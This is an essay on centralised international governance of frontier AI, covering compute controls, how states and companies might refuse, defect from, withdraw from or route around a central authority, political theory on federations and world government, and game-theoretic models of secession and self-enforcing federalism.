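# Fragmentation and defection under centralised governance of frontier AI

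## What central oversight of frontier AI would mean, and how parties can leave it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these systems. Researchers have proposed placing oversight under one authority, either an international agency or a national regulator. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) asked whether international governance of AI can work through many separate bodies or needs a central organisation. Some later proposals would give a central authority a great deal of power. For example, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a worldwide regime that could prevent any training run above a set amount of computing power.

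States and companies might leave an authority that could license, limit or stop frontier AI development in this way. A government that expects military or economic gains from AI has a reason to continue its own programme, and a company that fails to get a licence has a reason to look for a country that does not require one. If the most capable developers leave, the authority no longer supervises the developers it was set up to supervise. A central body might also hold parties together, because a state may accept limits only when someone can assure it that its competitors accept them too.

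### Frontier AI and the control of computing power

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, defines frontier AI systems as those trained with the most computing power (compute) to date, which may threaten national security. (The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.) In 2024 that meant about 10<sup>26</sup> operations for one training run. OpenAI used roughly ten thousand times more compute for GPT-4 than for GPT-2, and Belfield thinks another jump of that size is possible by 2030. It would require a data centre drawing about 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. Few organisations can afford this, so an international regulator could concentrate on five to ten companies.

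Developers also need data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compared these inputs with compute on four properties, and compute was the only one to score high on any of them. It scored high on all four:

- Detectability: a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. By one estimate only about 140 data centres of the size class used for GPT-4 existed in 2023.
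- Excludability: whoever holds a chip can shut others out of it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost.
- Quantifiability: an inspector can count chips and measure their performance, which is much harder to do with talent.
- Supply chain concentration: one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, with lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

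Chip ownership is also concentrated. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But chip owners and frontier developers only partly overlap, and Epoch AI also finds that a lot of the world's AI compute is not used by the leading laboratories. An authority that watched only the laboratories would therefore miss a large stock of chips that others could rent.

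Regulating AI through compute becomes less effective as methods improve. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, so developers can train increasingly capable systems without crossing a fixed threshold. Sastry and colleagues add that controls give their targets an incentive to smuggle chips or build a separate supply chain. Controls on training also can't contain a model once its developer has published its weights, the learned numbers that anyone can then copy and run. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the best open-weight model at cyber tasks in October 2026, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier.

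### Degrees of centralisation

Centralisation is the degree to which oversight of an issue lies with a single authority. It has distinct levels, most of which have a precedent in another field.

| Degree | What the central body does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Assesses the evidence on capabilities and risks | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
| Common standards | Writes rules for national regulators to apply | The International Civil Aviation Organization |
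| Inspectorate | Checks facilities against the rules | The International Atomic Energy Agency |
| Licensing authority | Approves or refuses an activity in advance | A regulator that must approve each rocket launch |
| Single development project | Builds the technology on behalf of its members | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory |

A government can stay in a scientific panel and ignore its reports with little consequence. A licensing authority can stop a project worth billions, and a single joint project may require members to give up their own projects. CERN does not require this, but the joint American and allied project that Belfield describes would eventually absorb the remaining projects. Further down the table, a party risks more by staying and stands to gain more if the others stay too.

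A body can also gain powers after states have joined it. The first safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Its inspections are now intrusive, and by Belfield's count 178 of the 193 UN member states belong to it. Belfield would like an International AI Agency to grow gradually in the same way. A government deciding whether to join would have to consider the powers the agency might hold in twenty years as well as those in its founding treaty.

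Whether the authority is national or international changes what leaving means. Within a country, courts, legislatures and elections can settle which rule prevails. States have no agreed way to do this among themselves (Alter and Raustiala, 2018, *The Rise of International Regime Complexity*), and nobody can compel a state to accept a treaty or join an organisation (Helfer, 2005, *Exiting Treaties*). A company can only obey the law of the country where it operates, disobey it or move. The two levels can also work together. Belfield discusses one design in which an international body would certify whole jurisdictions, and another in which it would monitor companies and data centres and might inspect them itself. A national authority may also reach beyond its borders if it controls something that foreigners need. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands have used export controls to keep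 certain chips and chipmaking machines from China, which never agreed to those rules.

The opposite of a single authority is fragmentation, in which several bodies with different scopes, members and rules govern the same issue. *The Fragmentation of Global Governance Architectures* (Biermann, Pattberg and colleagues, 2009) treats fragmentation as a matter of degree, since hardly any issue has one set of rules that every relevant country accepts, and distinguishes three types. Fragmentation is synergistic when almost all countries belong to a core institution and the other arrangements fit closely around it, as with the treaties on the ozone layer. It is cooperative when the institutions are only loosely linked, or when some important countries stay outside the main one but continue to cooperate. The paper's example is the climate regime, with the United States outside the Kyoto Protocol.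 Fragmentation is conflictive when major countries back institutions with incompatible rules. Only this last type clearly resembles the breakdown that critics of centralisation fear, so the number of institutions is a poor measure of whether governance has failed.

A *regime complex* is a set of overlapping international institutions on one issue, with none in overall charge. Raustiala and Victor introduced the term in 2004 in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*. Such an arrangement allows *forum shopping*, in which a party chooses the body whose rules or membership suit it best and need not leave any of the others. In a trade dispute, for example, a government may be able to complain either to the World Trade Organization or under a regional agreement. Busch (2007) argues in *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade* that complainants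 make this choice strategically. In *The Politics of International Regime Complexity*, Alter and Meunier distinguish forum shopping from *regime shifting*, which aims to change the wider structure of rules rather than to win one favourable decision.

### Five ways of not being governed

A central overseer of frontier AI could be, for example, an agency founded by forty states. Every training run above a certain size would need its approval, and it could inspect data centres. A state or company that did not want to follow its rules would have five options.

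A state can stay outside central oversight by never joining. For example, a state with two frontier developers might decline to sign the treaty, and its companies would go on training as before. The state would have broken no promise, and the agency would have no legal authority over it.

Defection means breaking the rules while remaining formally bound by them. A member government might tell inspectors that a data centre is running weather forecasts while a company there trains an unlicensed model. It might also defect openly by starting a training run that the agency has refused. How often secret defection would be discovered depends on verification, the means by which parties check on each other. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the international proposals rely on tools that do not yet exist in a form fit for governance, such as compute meters built into chips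 and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules. Without such tools, members might be unable to tell which of the others are cheating.

A member can withdraw by giving the notice that the treaty requires, for example after a change of government. Helfer criticises scholars of international relations for tending to recognise only two choices, cooperation and defection. A state that withdraws acts publicly and usually legally, and it faces different sanctions and a different loss of reputation from a state that cheats. It may not want to leave permanently. The United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, to put pressure on them, and returned once they had changed.

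Dissatisfied states can found a rival body. For example, ten states that think the agency's threshold is too low might set up their own organisation with a higher one and recognise each other's licences. Morse and Keohane (2014), in *Contested multilateralism*, call this competitive regime creation. In their account, it becomes possible when a dissatisfied coalition cannot change the existing body from within and has a workable alternative outside the body that would serve its interests. The founders can keep their old membership, but some give it up. Iceland withdrew from the international whaling convention in 1992, established the North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission with other pro-whaling states, and rejoined the convention in 2002.

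A company can avoid central oversight by moving itself or its compute elsewhere. For example, a developer in a member state could rent a data centre in a country outside the agency and train its next model there, even if its home government has kept all its commitments. *AI regulation* describes such moves, known as regulatory arbitrage, as a game in three steps: a government regulates, companies adapt or try to evade the rules, and the government then tolerates some evasion or extends its rules across borders. Arbitrage gives states a reason to regulate together. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) treats it as one of four such reasons, and finds strong benefits from international oversight of compute providers but lower or mixed benefits for chip distribution.

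These options reinforce one another. A state that never joined can host companies that relocate, and a rival body can leave a withdrawing state less isolated. Withdrawal figures capture only one of these options, so an agency that no member has ever left may look stable even though the most important states never joined or several members are cheating.

### Telling cause from coincidence

If a central agency exists by 2035 and the governance of frontier AI is badly fragmented, the agency may be to blame. Members may have left because they found its licensing too slow or its inspections too intrusive. Helfer lists new treaty obligations and the expansion of an organisation's functions among the developments that lead states to leave.

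But the fragmentation may have come first. Biermann and colleagues describe the World Trade Organization and the World Intellectual Property Organization as attempts to deal with governance that was already fragmented. Comparing such fields with others at a single point in time would show central bodies and fragmentation together, which might wrongly suggest that the central bodies caused the fragmentation. AI governance could also become a patchwork without a central authority causing it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports the view that a regime complex may emerge instead of a single agency on the nuclear model.

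Rivalry could also produce both calls for central control and refusals to accept it. Two states racing for an advantage in AI each have a reason to want an authority that restrains the other and to resist being restrained themselves. Calls and refusals would then rise together, even if the design of the authority made no difference. Morse and Keohane give this explanation some support. In their account, dissatisfaction with international institutions typically comes from changes in the outside world or in what states want, and only occasionally from the institutions' own practices. But their cases come from fields such as health, security and intellectual property, and they offer a framework for describing such conflicts, not a tested theory of what causes them.

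The timing of departures can be misleading evidence of whether the agency's powers or rivalry between states caused them. Morse and Keohane note that states sometimes set up alternatives because they expect an institution to disappoint them, so a state might leave before the agency gains the power that drives it out. Who leaves would be more informative. If the agency's powers are the cause, the states and companies they constrain most should leave first, whichever bloc they belong to. If rivalry is the cause, departures should follow alliances, and members of one bloc should leave even when the rules place little burden on them. It would also help to see whether states return when the agency gives up some of its authority, or stay away until relations with their rivals improve.

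Comparisons also help. The best would compare two fields with similar rivalries but different degrees of centralisation, or follow one organisation through a sudden increase in its powers while its membership stayed the same. The choice of cases can still distort the result. Governments may grant strong powers mainly where they already trust one another, which would make strong bodies look more stable than their powers alone would make them. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning groups to a central authority, but the players do not have a state's interests at stake. For single cases, Alter and Meunier asked the contributors to their symposium what would probably have happened without parallel institutions. The answers are informed judgements about outcomes that nobody can observe.

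None of these checks is yet possible for AI, because there has never been an international authority with binding power over frontier AI for states to cheat or leave. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the proposals for controlling compute as conceptual or in early negotiation. The nearest direct evidence comes from national controls on AI, under which a company can break the rules or move abroad but cannot give notice and withdraw.

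## Why concentrated authority may break apart, according to political theory

Philosophers and political scientists have long debated whether one authority can govern many peoples without breaking apart. Some expect it to fail because it has too much power, others because it has too little. Their arguments concern authorities that rule territories, such as kingdoms, federations and a possible world government, so they apply only partly to an authority over frontier AI.

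### Kant on universal monarchy

In the *First Supplement* to his essay *Perpetual Peace* (1795), the German philosopher Immanuel Kant preferred separate states to a world in which one power had absorbed all the others, even though he regarded their separation as a state of war. He thought that "laws always lose in vigor what government gains in extent", and that a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then fall into anarchy. He hoped for a federation of republics that would keep the peace without governing its members.

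The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) finds two objections in Kant, that a world government would be tyrannical and that it would be weak. Weakness might lead to tyranny, although a government that cannot enforce its laws seems unable to oppress anyone. A distant ruler whose laws people ignore may turn to force, which destroys the loyalties that public order depends on, and the state collapses when force no longer suffices. Read this way, the argument needs four premises: laws weaken with distance, a world ruler would face no effective check, despotism eventually destroys itself, and peoples stay different enough to resist a common government.

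The premise about distance was more plausible in 1795, when a message could take months to cross an ocean. India's elected government now governs more people than lived on Earth then. Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State is Inevitable*, argues that modern technology lets a government project force across the whole planet. He also cites Robert Carneiro's estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, compared with about 200 today. Political units have therefore grown enormously without laws losing their force. The trend partly reversed in the twentieth century, when colonial empires broke up into many new states. But those empires had lasted for generations at the same size, so size alone can't explain why they fell when they did.

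Kant's second premise applies to monarchy much better than to government in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his ultimate ideal remained a world republic of free and equal individuals, and he condemned universal monarchy because it undermines that freedom and equality. He also argued in the *First Supplement* that even a "race of devils" could organise a state if they were intelligent. Its constitution would set their selfish inclinations against each other, so that they behaved in public as if they had none. If this works within a state, there is no obvious reason why it could not work above states. Kant mainly answered that existing states did not want a world republic, which is a reason to doubt that one could begin but little reason to doubt that it would last.

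The step from despotism to anarchy is the weakest part of the argument. Wendt accepts that people denied equal standing will eventually resist, but he also points out that unequal political orders have survived for long periods. Subjects may fear punishment, struggle to organise, or believe they deserve no better. A despotism breaks apart only if its subjects or provinces can act against it, and a despot has strong reasons to prevent that.

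Kant's fourth premise has more support. He thought that differences of language and religion kept peoples apart, and that peace should come from a balance among them. The national movements that ended the colonial empires are evidence for this, although countries such as Switzerland and India have held together despite having several languages and religions. Economists have since modelled the same tension as a trade-off between the advantages of size and the difficulty of governing people who want different things.

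### Confederations with a weak centre

In 1787 Alexander Hamilton and James Madison defended a proposed constitution that would give the United States a stronger central government. Under the existing Articles of Confederation, Congress could ask the states for money but could not tax anyone. Hamilton and Madison complained in *The Federalist* that the union could not pay its foreign creditors, borrow on public credit or end the British occupation of posts in the Northwest, according to the University of Louisville's *On the Defects in the Articles of Confederation*.

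Hamilton, in *Federalist No. 15*, blamed the American Confederation's failures on its practice of making laws for states instead of individuals. A court can fine a person who ignores a law, but when a member state ignores one, a confederation can only ask again or use force against a whole government. Hamilton also described how states could stop complying without opposing the union. When some fell behind on their payments, others asked why they should carry more than their share and stopped paying too.

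Madison and Hamilton give the example of the Dutch Republic in *Federalist No. 20*, which they describe as a union of seven sovereign provinces where important decisions required the agreement of every province and every city. They argue that a constitution this weak leads either to dissolution or to usurpation, because in an emergency someone will seize the powers that the government lacks. In their account a lack of power can lead to tyranny, the reverse of Kant's argument that excessive power leads to anarchy.

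The Dutch example is weaker than Hamilton and Madison made it sound. The Tenth Amendment Center, an American group that campaigns for limits on federal power, objects that the Dutch economy thrived from the late sixteenth century with little central planning. The republic was in crisis when the essay appeared, with internal unrest and a foreign invasion, but it lasted about two hundred years, which makes it a poor example of inevitable collapse. Hamilton and Madison were also trying to persuade New York to ratify the constitution, so they had a reason to dwell on confederations that had failed. Their account of non-payment is stronger, because the mechanism it describes does not depend on any one historical case.

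### Federations as bargains

In *Federalism: Origin, Operation, Significance* (1964), the political scientist William Riker described a federation as a bargain between politicians. The leaders who offer the bargain want more territory from which to raise taxes and soldiers, but cannot or do not want to conquer it. The leaders who accept give up some independence in return for protection from a military threat or a share in the strength of a larger state. Each level of government has the final decision on some matters. Riker thought that the party system largely determined whether the bargain lasted. Where national politicians depend on local party organisations, they cannot easily override local governments.

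Not every federation began this way. Belgium became one when a unitary state handed powers to its regions. But *Self-Enforcing Federalism* (de Figueiredo, 2005) starts from a problem that Riker's account raises for federations created by formerly independent states. The central government needs enough authority to provide common goods and police the members, but not so much that it takes over all public authority. No higher power enforces the bargain, so it must be self-enforcing, meaning both the centre and the members must prefer keeping it to breaking it.

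In an earlier draft, de Figueiredo and Weingast (1997) state this as two dilemmas: how to prevent the national government from overwhelming its members, and how to prevent the members from free-riding, or enjoying the common benefits without contributing. The powers that help the centre discipline free-riders also make it easier for the centre to overwhelm everyone, so limiting those powers makes free-riding harder to prevent. They analyse the problem with a series of games.

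#### When members do not need a centre

The first game has N states and no central government. In each period, each state either pays 1 into a common fund or pays nothing. The fund grows by a factor β, and all the states share it equally, including those that paid nothing. β is greater than 1 but less than N, so the group gains if everyone pays, but each state does better in that period by not paying. A gain in the next period is worth δ times the same gain now, where δ is between 0 and 1.

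Suppose that every state pays until one fails to, after which nobody ever pays again. A state that always pays gains β − 1 in each period. A state that stops gains β(N − 1)/N once and nothing afterwards. If βδ is less than 1, the threat works only in groups up to a certain size:

N<sub>max</sub> = β(1 − δ) / (1 − βδ)

With β = 1.5 and δ = 0.6, up to six states can cooperate without a centre. If the states care less about the future and δ falls to 0.5, at most three can. Cooperation is harder in larger groups because each state's own contribution accounts for less of what it receives, so it loses less by not contributing. It is also harder when states cannot see who has contributed. A few patient states with large common gains and good information about each other therefore do not need a federation.

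#### How the centre polices and extracts

The second game adds a central government. Each period has four steps:

1. Each state pays 1 to the centre, pays nothing, or leaves permanently.
2. Each failure to pay comes to light with probability q.
3. The centre spends an amount x on each state, and it can fine states an amount f.
4. Each state receives benefits worth βx, minus its payment and any fine. The centre keeps what it has not spent.

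A state that stops paying its contribution, set at 1, is caught with probability q and fined f. The centre can therefore prevent free-riding only if the expected fine, qf, is at least 1. For example, if it detects one offence in four, the fine must be at least four times the contribution. The centre therefore needs both information about who has stopped paying and the power to punish them.

These same powers give a government with interests of its own control over the members' money. The centre keeps 1 − x from each state, but in any period it could keep the whole contribution. The states restrain it by threatening to leave together if it ever spends less than they agreed. Taking everything would therefore gain it 1 from each state now and nothing afterwards, while keeping the agreement gains it 1 − x from each state indefinitely. It prefers to keep the agreement as long as x is no more than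 δ. The states will stay only if βx is at least 1. An arrangement can therefore last if x lies between 1/β and δ, which is possible only when the common gains are large enough.

The threat works because the states make it jointly. If only one state left, the centre would lose that state's future payments but keep everyone else's. The states also threaten to stop paying if the centre fines a member that no one has shown to be at fault, so the centre cannot profit from false accusations.

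To act together, the states must agree on what counts as a violation, and the main role of a constitution in the model is to establish this agreement. Many divisions of the gains are possible, and without an agreed threshold each state might wait for the others to object. If the states can choose the threshold beforehand, they choose the highest x that the centre will accept. This gives them the largest share and produces the most common goods, because money the centre keeps for itself doesn't grow by the factor β.

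#### Why more power changes the bargain

In the full model, a state also loses something by leaving, for example because the centre may use force against it. The states decide how much power to give the centre. More power makes the centre better at providing common goods but also increases the loss from leaving. The draft assumes that the centre collects what a departing state loses, for example as a payment to avoid war.

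The following figures illustrate the effect for δ = 0.9 and β = 1.5, assuming that fines are high enough to prevent free-riding.

| Cost of leaving | Lowest x at which a state stays | Highest x the centre will honour | A state's largest net gain per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.08 |

With a leaving cost of 2, a state will stay even if membership makes it 0.2 worse off each period, because it would lose just as much by leaving. The centre can also keep more for itself. Giving the centre more power might still be worthwhile if it made the common goods more valuable, but β would have to rise from 1.5 to 1.875 before the states could do as well as they did when leaving was free. The states should stop adding to the centre's power when the next increase would raise the cost of leaving by more than it improves the common goods.

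The centre can demand more from states that would find it hardest to leave, so a federation may lose a strong member while continuing to exploit weak ones. The draft finds that a centre that designs the system makes leaving harder and keeps a larger share of the gains.

A federation can therefore solve both dilemmas if the common gains are large, detection and fines are sufficient, members agree on the limits of central power, and leaving remains easy enough for their joint threat to be credible. These conditions are hard to meet. Carrying out the joint threat would also destroy the federation and all its benefits, so members may hesitate to do it over a minor violation, which gives the centre room to expand its powers gradually. Whether members should have a legal right to leave is a separate question, since how hard it is to leave depends on much more than law.

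### The early United States, Russia and overlapping safeguards

De Figueiredo, McFaul and Weingast (2007), in *Constructing Self-Enforcing Federalism in the Early United States and Modern Russia*, apply the theory to two federations and see strong parallels between Russia and the United States under the Articles of Confederation. They suggest that when the Russian centre is too strong, it can extract more from the regions, and the regions no longer benefit from keeping the federal bargain.

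The United States tried to correct a weak centre. Its 1787 constitution gave Congress the power to tax individuals, so a state could no longer undermine the union just by declining to pay. States could still resist in other ways, and in 1832 South Carolina declared federal tariffs void within its borders. President Andrew Jackson threatened to use force, Congress lowered the tariffs, and the state withdrew its declaration. In the model's terms, the centre combined a credible penalty with a better share for the dissatisfied member. The same combination failed in 1861, when eleven states seceded over slavery and only a civil war brought them back.

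In the 1990s several Russian regions withheld taxes or negotiated special terms. Tatarstan refused to sign the Federation Treaty of 1992 and obtained its own treaty two years later. In the following decade President Vladimir Putin strengthened Moscow's control and ended the direct election of regional governors. The regions lost much of their bargaining power, yet the federation did not break apart. The model can explain this through exit costs, since Moscow had fought two wars in Chechnya after the region declared independence. A central authority can therefore survive after its members stop benefiting from it, so a union's survival is not good evidence that its members are satisfied. Two cases can illustrate the model but can't test it, particularly because nobody can measure in advance how much a region would lose by leaving.

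Jenna Bednar's *The Robust Federation* (2009) offers a less blunt alternative to the joint threat. It argues that no single safeguard can hold a federation together, but that several imperfect ones may do so in combination. Courts can correct small violations with little disruption, although they depend on governments to obey them. Divided powers within the central government make it harder for one faction to take over. Parties that compete at both levels give politicians a reason to respect both, and voters can remove leaders who overreach. Governments can also retaliate against each other, which is the harshest response and the most likely to damage the union. Because these safeguards respond to different violations and fail for different reasons, one may work when another does not. The argument depends on the safeguards being independent of each other, because a ruling party that controls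 the courts, the legislature and the regional governments can disable most of them together.

### Whether a world state would hold together

Wendt argues, against Kant, that a world state is inevitable and would be stable. He defines a state as an organisation with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. His world state could be quite decentralised. Countries could keep their own armies and cultures and run their own economies, as long as a common authority could make binding decisions about the use of force.

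Wendt's argument begins with two pressures. The first is military competition. States that cannot rely on anyone else for protection keep developing better weapons, which makes war more destructive. Here he builds on the political scientist Daniel Deudney, who compared states before nuclear weapons to billiard balls and states since then to eggs. The second pressure is a desire for recognition. Individuals and groups want others to accept them as having rights and legitimate standing, and will sometimes risk their lives for it.

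Together these pressures move the world through five stages. At first states recognise no rights in each other, and each may try to destroy the rest. They then accept each other's sovereignty but continue to fight limited wars. As war becomes too costly, they agree to settle disputes peacefully. They next promise to defend each other, since a peaceful state may still face an aggressor. Wendt thinks this fourth stage, collective security, also fails to last, because any member may leave and rearm and because no state's recognition is secure while others can withdraw it. The fifth stage, a world state, removes both problems by making recognition enforceable. Wendt guessed that this would happen within 100 to 200 years, and allowed for setbacks.

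Wendt agrees with Kant that a world empire that denied its subjects equal standing would not last, because they would eventually try to break away. He concedes that a world state able to prevent secession by force would be secure only temporarily, so its stability would have to come from equal recognition. He thinks nationalism supports this view, since in 1945 most people lived in empires that did not recognise them as full subjects, and many of them fought for independence. This increases the number of states in the short run but, in his account, makes a consensual union possible later. On tyranny, he replies that large democracies already manage great distances between citizens and government, and that powerful states today can kill foreigners without answering to them.

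This makes the claim of stability partly true by definition. If a world state became despotic, it would no longer be the kind that Wendt calls stable, so its collapse would not count against the theory. The important question is whether a world state that began with equal recognition would continue to provide it. The two dilemmas apply here too, because a centre strong enough to stop any member from leaving has also weakened the threat of departure, which was the main restraint on its abuse of power.

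Critics have also attacked the claim that a world state is inevitable. In an exchange with Wendt (Shannon and Wendt 2005), Vaughn Shannon objects that a theory in which history moves towards a fixed end denies human agency. Wendt had already replied in the original article that people still choose the path and its speed. After Wendt returned to the thesis in a 2015 lecture, Timothy Burns argued in an essay for the World Government Research Network that the evidence does not show a world state to be inevitable, and that abandoning the nation state would lead to despotism. Koenig-Archibugi, in *The controversial case for a world government*, rejects the prediction of despotism and considers world government more plausible and desirable than its reputation suggests.

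The strongest states are the hardest to bring under a common authority. Wendt admits that they can manage alone and have the least to gain from submitting to one. He expects them to change their minds as destructive weapons spread to weaker states and make independence less safe, but they might try to stop the weapons from spreading instead. Wendt also acknowledges that nuclear deterrence makes life without a world government more tolerable, because a state that expects retaliation has a reason not to attack. In the eighteenth century, Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought that Europe's rulers would never voluntarily form a federation and that only a revolution could create one. He feared that the revolution might do more harm in a moment than the federation would prevent for ages.

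*The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) notes that some scholars want a formal world state while others argue for a much looser system. Deudney, who is in the second group, argues in *Bounding Power* (2007) that people face danger both from the absence of government and from a government that nobody can restrain. He uses the word *negarchy* for a third arrangement, in which members restrain each other and no one rules the rest. His main historical example is the United States between 1787 and 1861, where the states kept armed militias and the central government had only a small army. For nuclear weapons, he favours arms control and institutions that limit what every state can do with them.

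Deudney's proposal avoids creating a centre that can overwhelm its members, but it depends on the members continuing to restrain each other. The American example lasted for about seventy years and ended in civil war. It shows that states can share an authority for several generations while keeping most of the means of violence themselves, but also that mutual restraint can fail when members disagree deeply about something other than the centre's powers.

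### Authority over a technology instead of a territory

Kant, Riker and Wendt had territorial governments in mind, so applying their theories to an authority over frontier AI is an inference. Kant's premise about distance probably doesn't hold, at least at first, because the authority might supervise only a handful of companies and their largest data centres. If training becomes cheaper, the authority will have to watch many more places, and its task will become more like governing a large territory.

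Hamilton objected that the Articles of Confederation made laws for states rather than individuals. An international body that certified whole countries would have the same weakness, because when a member failed to act, the body could only withdraw that member's certificate or ask other governments to impose penalties. Monitoring companies directly is closer to Hamilton's remedy of making laws for individuals, but the body would still have no police or courts of its own and would need a government's permission to enter a data centre.

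The federalism model assumes that a state loses the common benefits when it leaves. This assumption probably fails for AI safety. If the remaining members continue to limit dangerous training, a state that has left is also safer, without having to limit its own training. In the example with δ = 0.9 and β = 1.5, no division of the gains could keep a member whose position outside was worth more than 0.35 per period, unless it also lost something else by leaving. The authority would need to offer something that outsiders could not have, such as access to chips or to the members' models.

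The threat of losing access to chips could strongly deter members from leaving, but the authority would not necessarily control that access. Its power to punish would depend on the few members that control the chip supply chain, and they could refuse to use that control against an ally or use it for their own purposes. A weak member might be unable to leave, while a strong one could leave with little harm to itself. This arrangement is less balanced than the one in the model, where the states restrain the centre by threatening it jointly.

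The model also assumes that members interact repeatedly and care about the future. A state that expected one successful training run to give it a lasting military advantage might not be deterred by the threat of later punishment, since the others might no longer be able to impose it. δ would then be low, and cooperation would fail even in a small group. If AI capabilities instead advanced in steps that rivals could soon match, the threat of losing future cooperation would still discourage defection.

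On the other hand, a powerful centre is less necessary when only a few states are important. If the governments that host most frontier developers could reliably observe each other's training runs, they might restrain each other without giving anyone authority over them. De Figueiredo and Weingast mention that a central body can also collect and share information so that reputations work better, although their model omits this function. An AI inspectorate with few powers could do this. It could do little to overwhelm its members, but it would depend on verification tools that do not yet exist in a usable form.

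The danger of despotism depends on what the authority controls. A licensing agency with no army and no tax revenue could delay projects and favour some companies over others, but it could not rule its members. A single joint project that built the most capable AI systems on everyone's behalf might be able to rule them if its systems became a major source of military and economic power. Kant's fear of an unchecked centre and Deudney's case for mutual restraint are much more relevant to a joint project. Its members could apply Deudney's approach by dividing control of the chips, the trained models and the inspectors among different states, so that no state could use the systems alone.

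## Whether members should have a right to leave

The founders of an AI authority would have to decide whether members may leave it lawfully, on what grounds and with how much notice. A right to leave protects members from an authority that abuses its powers, but weakens the promises they make to each other. Scholars of federations and treaties have argued about this trade-off for decades, and disagree about whether such a right makes departures more likely.

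### Leaving and complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that members or customers disappointed by an organisation can respond in two ways. They can stay and complain, which he called voice, or leave, which he called exit. He later described these as the main active reactions to discontent in *Exit, Voice, and the State*.

The idea came from Nigeria's railways, which performed badly even though they competed with lorries. The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* recounts Hirschman's explanation that the businesses most likely to complain loudly had already switched to lorries. The managers did not much mind losing these customers because the government owned and subsidised the railways. An AI authority could decline in the same way. The members with the most advanced AI companies would probably understand its mistakes best,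 and if they left first, the others might not know how to correct them.

However, an organisation can easily ignore members who have no way to leave. Hirschman thought that being able to leave makes people less willing to complain but gives their complaints more force, so complaints work best when leaving is possible but not too easy. He later concluded that departures can also prompt protest, since the flight of thousands of East Germans through Hungary in 1989 encouraged others to protest at home. A right to leave would strengthen some states' complaints much more than others'. An AI authority would have to take a threat to leave from the United States or China seriously, but it could survive the loss of most other members.

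### The dispute over a right to secede

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used Hirschman's argument in 1991 to oppose a constitutional right to secede. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Secession*, he feared that discontented minorities would stop trying to persuade the majority and would instead leave when they lost a vote, or gain a veto by threatening to leave. A region with economic power could demand concessions unrelated to its complaint. Members would also hesitate to invest in a long-term common project that one of them could abandon. Tsai (2020), in *a more orderly disunion*, draws a similar lesson from Hirschman and recommends giving dissatisfied groups more voice, for example through democratic reforms, instead of new incentives to leave.

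The philosopher Allen Buchanan replied that Sunstein had overlooked the option of making the right hard to use. Ethiopia's constitution, for example, requires two supermajorities and a waiting period. Weinstock (2001) argues in *Constitutionalizing the right to secede* that a regulated right can even discourage secession. Clear hurdles make secession less useful as an everyday threat, and a minority that knows it can leave later has less reason to leave now.

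Buchanan also thinks a group needs a grievance before it has a moral right to secede without the state's consent. The grievance could be serious and persistent violations of human rights or, in some cases, the state's repeated violation of an agreement on self-government. Other philosophers think a majority vote in the region is enough. Under Buchanan's view, a member might have a right to leave an AI authority if the authority kept refusing licences to one bloc's companies while granting them to another's. A new government that just wanted to train larger models would have no such right. Someone would have to judge whether the grievance was genuine, and states rarely accept an outside judge on matters of national security.

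Some members may refuse to join at all unless they can leave. *Federalism, political imbalance, and the right to secession* (Leventoglu, Vanberg and Waggoner, 2025) shows this with a model of two states. Alone, the states produce π<sub>1</sub> and π<sub>2</sub> in each period. In a union they produce K(π<sub>1</sub> + π<sub>2</sub>), where K is greater than 1. The stronger state has probability p of controlling how they divide this output, and otherwise the weaker state controls it. A state that dislikes the proposed division can block it, and each state then receives what it would have produced alone, minus a loss of c. If the union allows secession, that state can also leave, and each state then loses s once.

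Without a right to leave, the state in control offers the other only π − c, just enough to prevent blocking and less than it would earn alone. The weaker state will therefore join only if it expects to be in control often enough to make up for this:

p ≤ 1 − c/T, where T = (K − 1)(π<sub>1</sub> + π<sub>2</sub>) + 2c

If a state can leave and leaving costs less than deadlock, a dominant state has to offer the weaker one more. The weaker state will then join as long as p, the share of the time the stronger state is in control, is below (T − c)/(T − c + s). Here T is what the two states together gain each period by avoiding deadlock, c is what deadlock costs each state, and s is the cost of leaving. Suppose that each state produces 10 alone, union adds 20%, deadlock costs each state 2 and leaving costs 1. Without a right to leave, the weaker state joins only if the stronger one is in control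 at most 75% of the time. With the right, the limit rises to about 86%. If leaving cost as much as deadlock, the right would not change the limit.

Neither state leaves in this model, because the stronger state pays the weaker one enough to stay. Sunstein might see the extra payment as a concession to blackmail, but it allows a union that both states prefer to independence. The model assumes that both sides know all the costs, so no threat goes wrong. It also rules out strategies that punish past behaviour, the kind that restrained the centre in de Figueiredo and Weingast's model.

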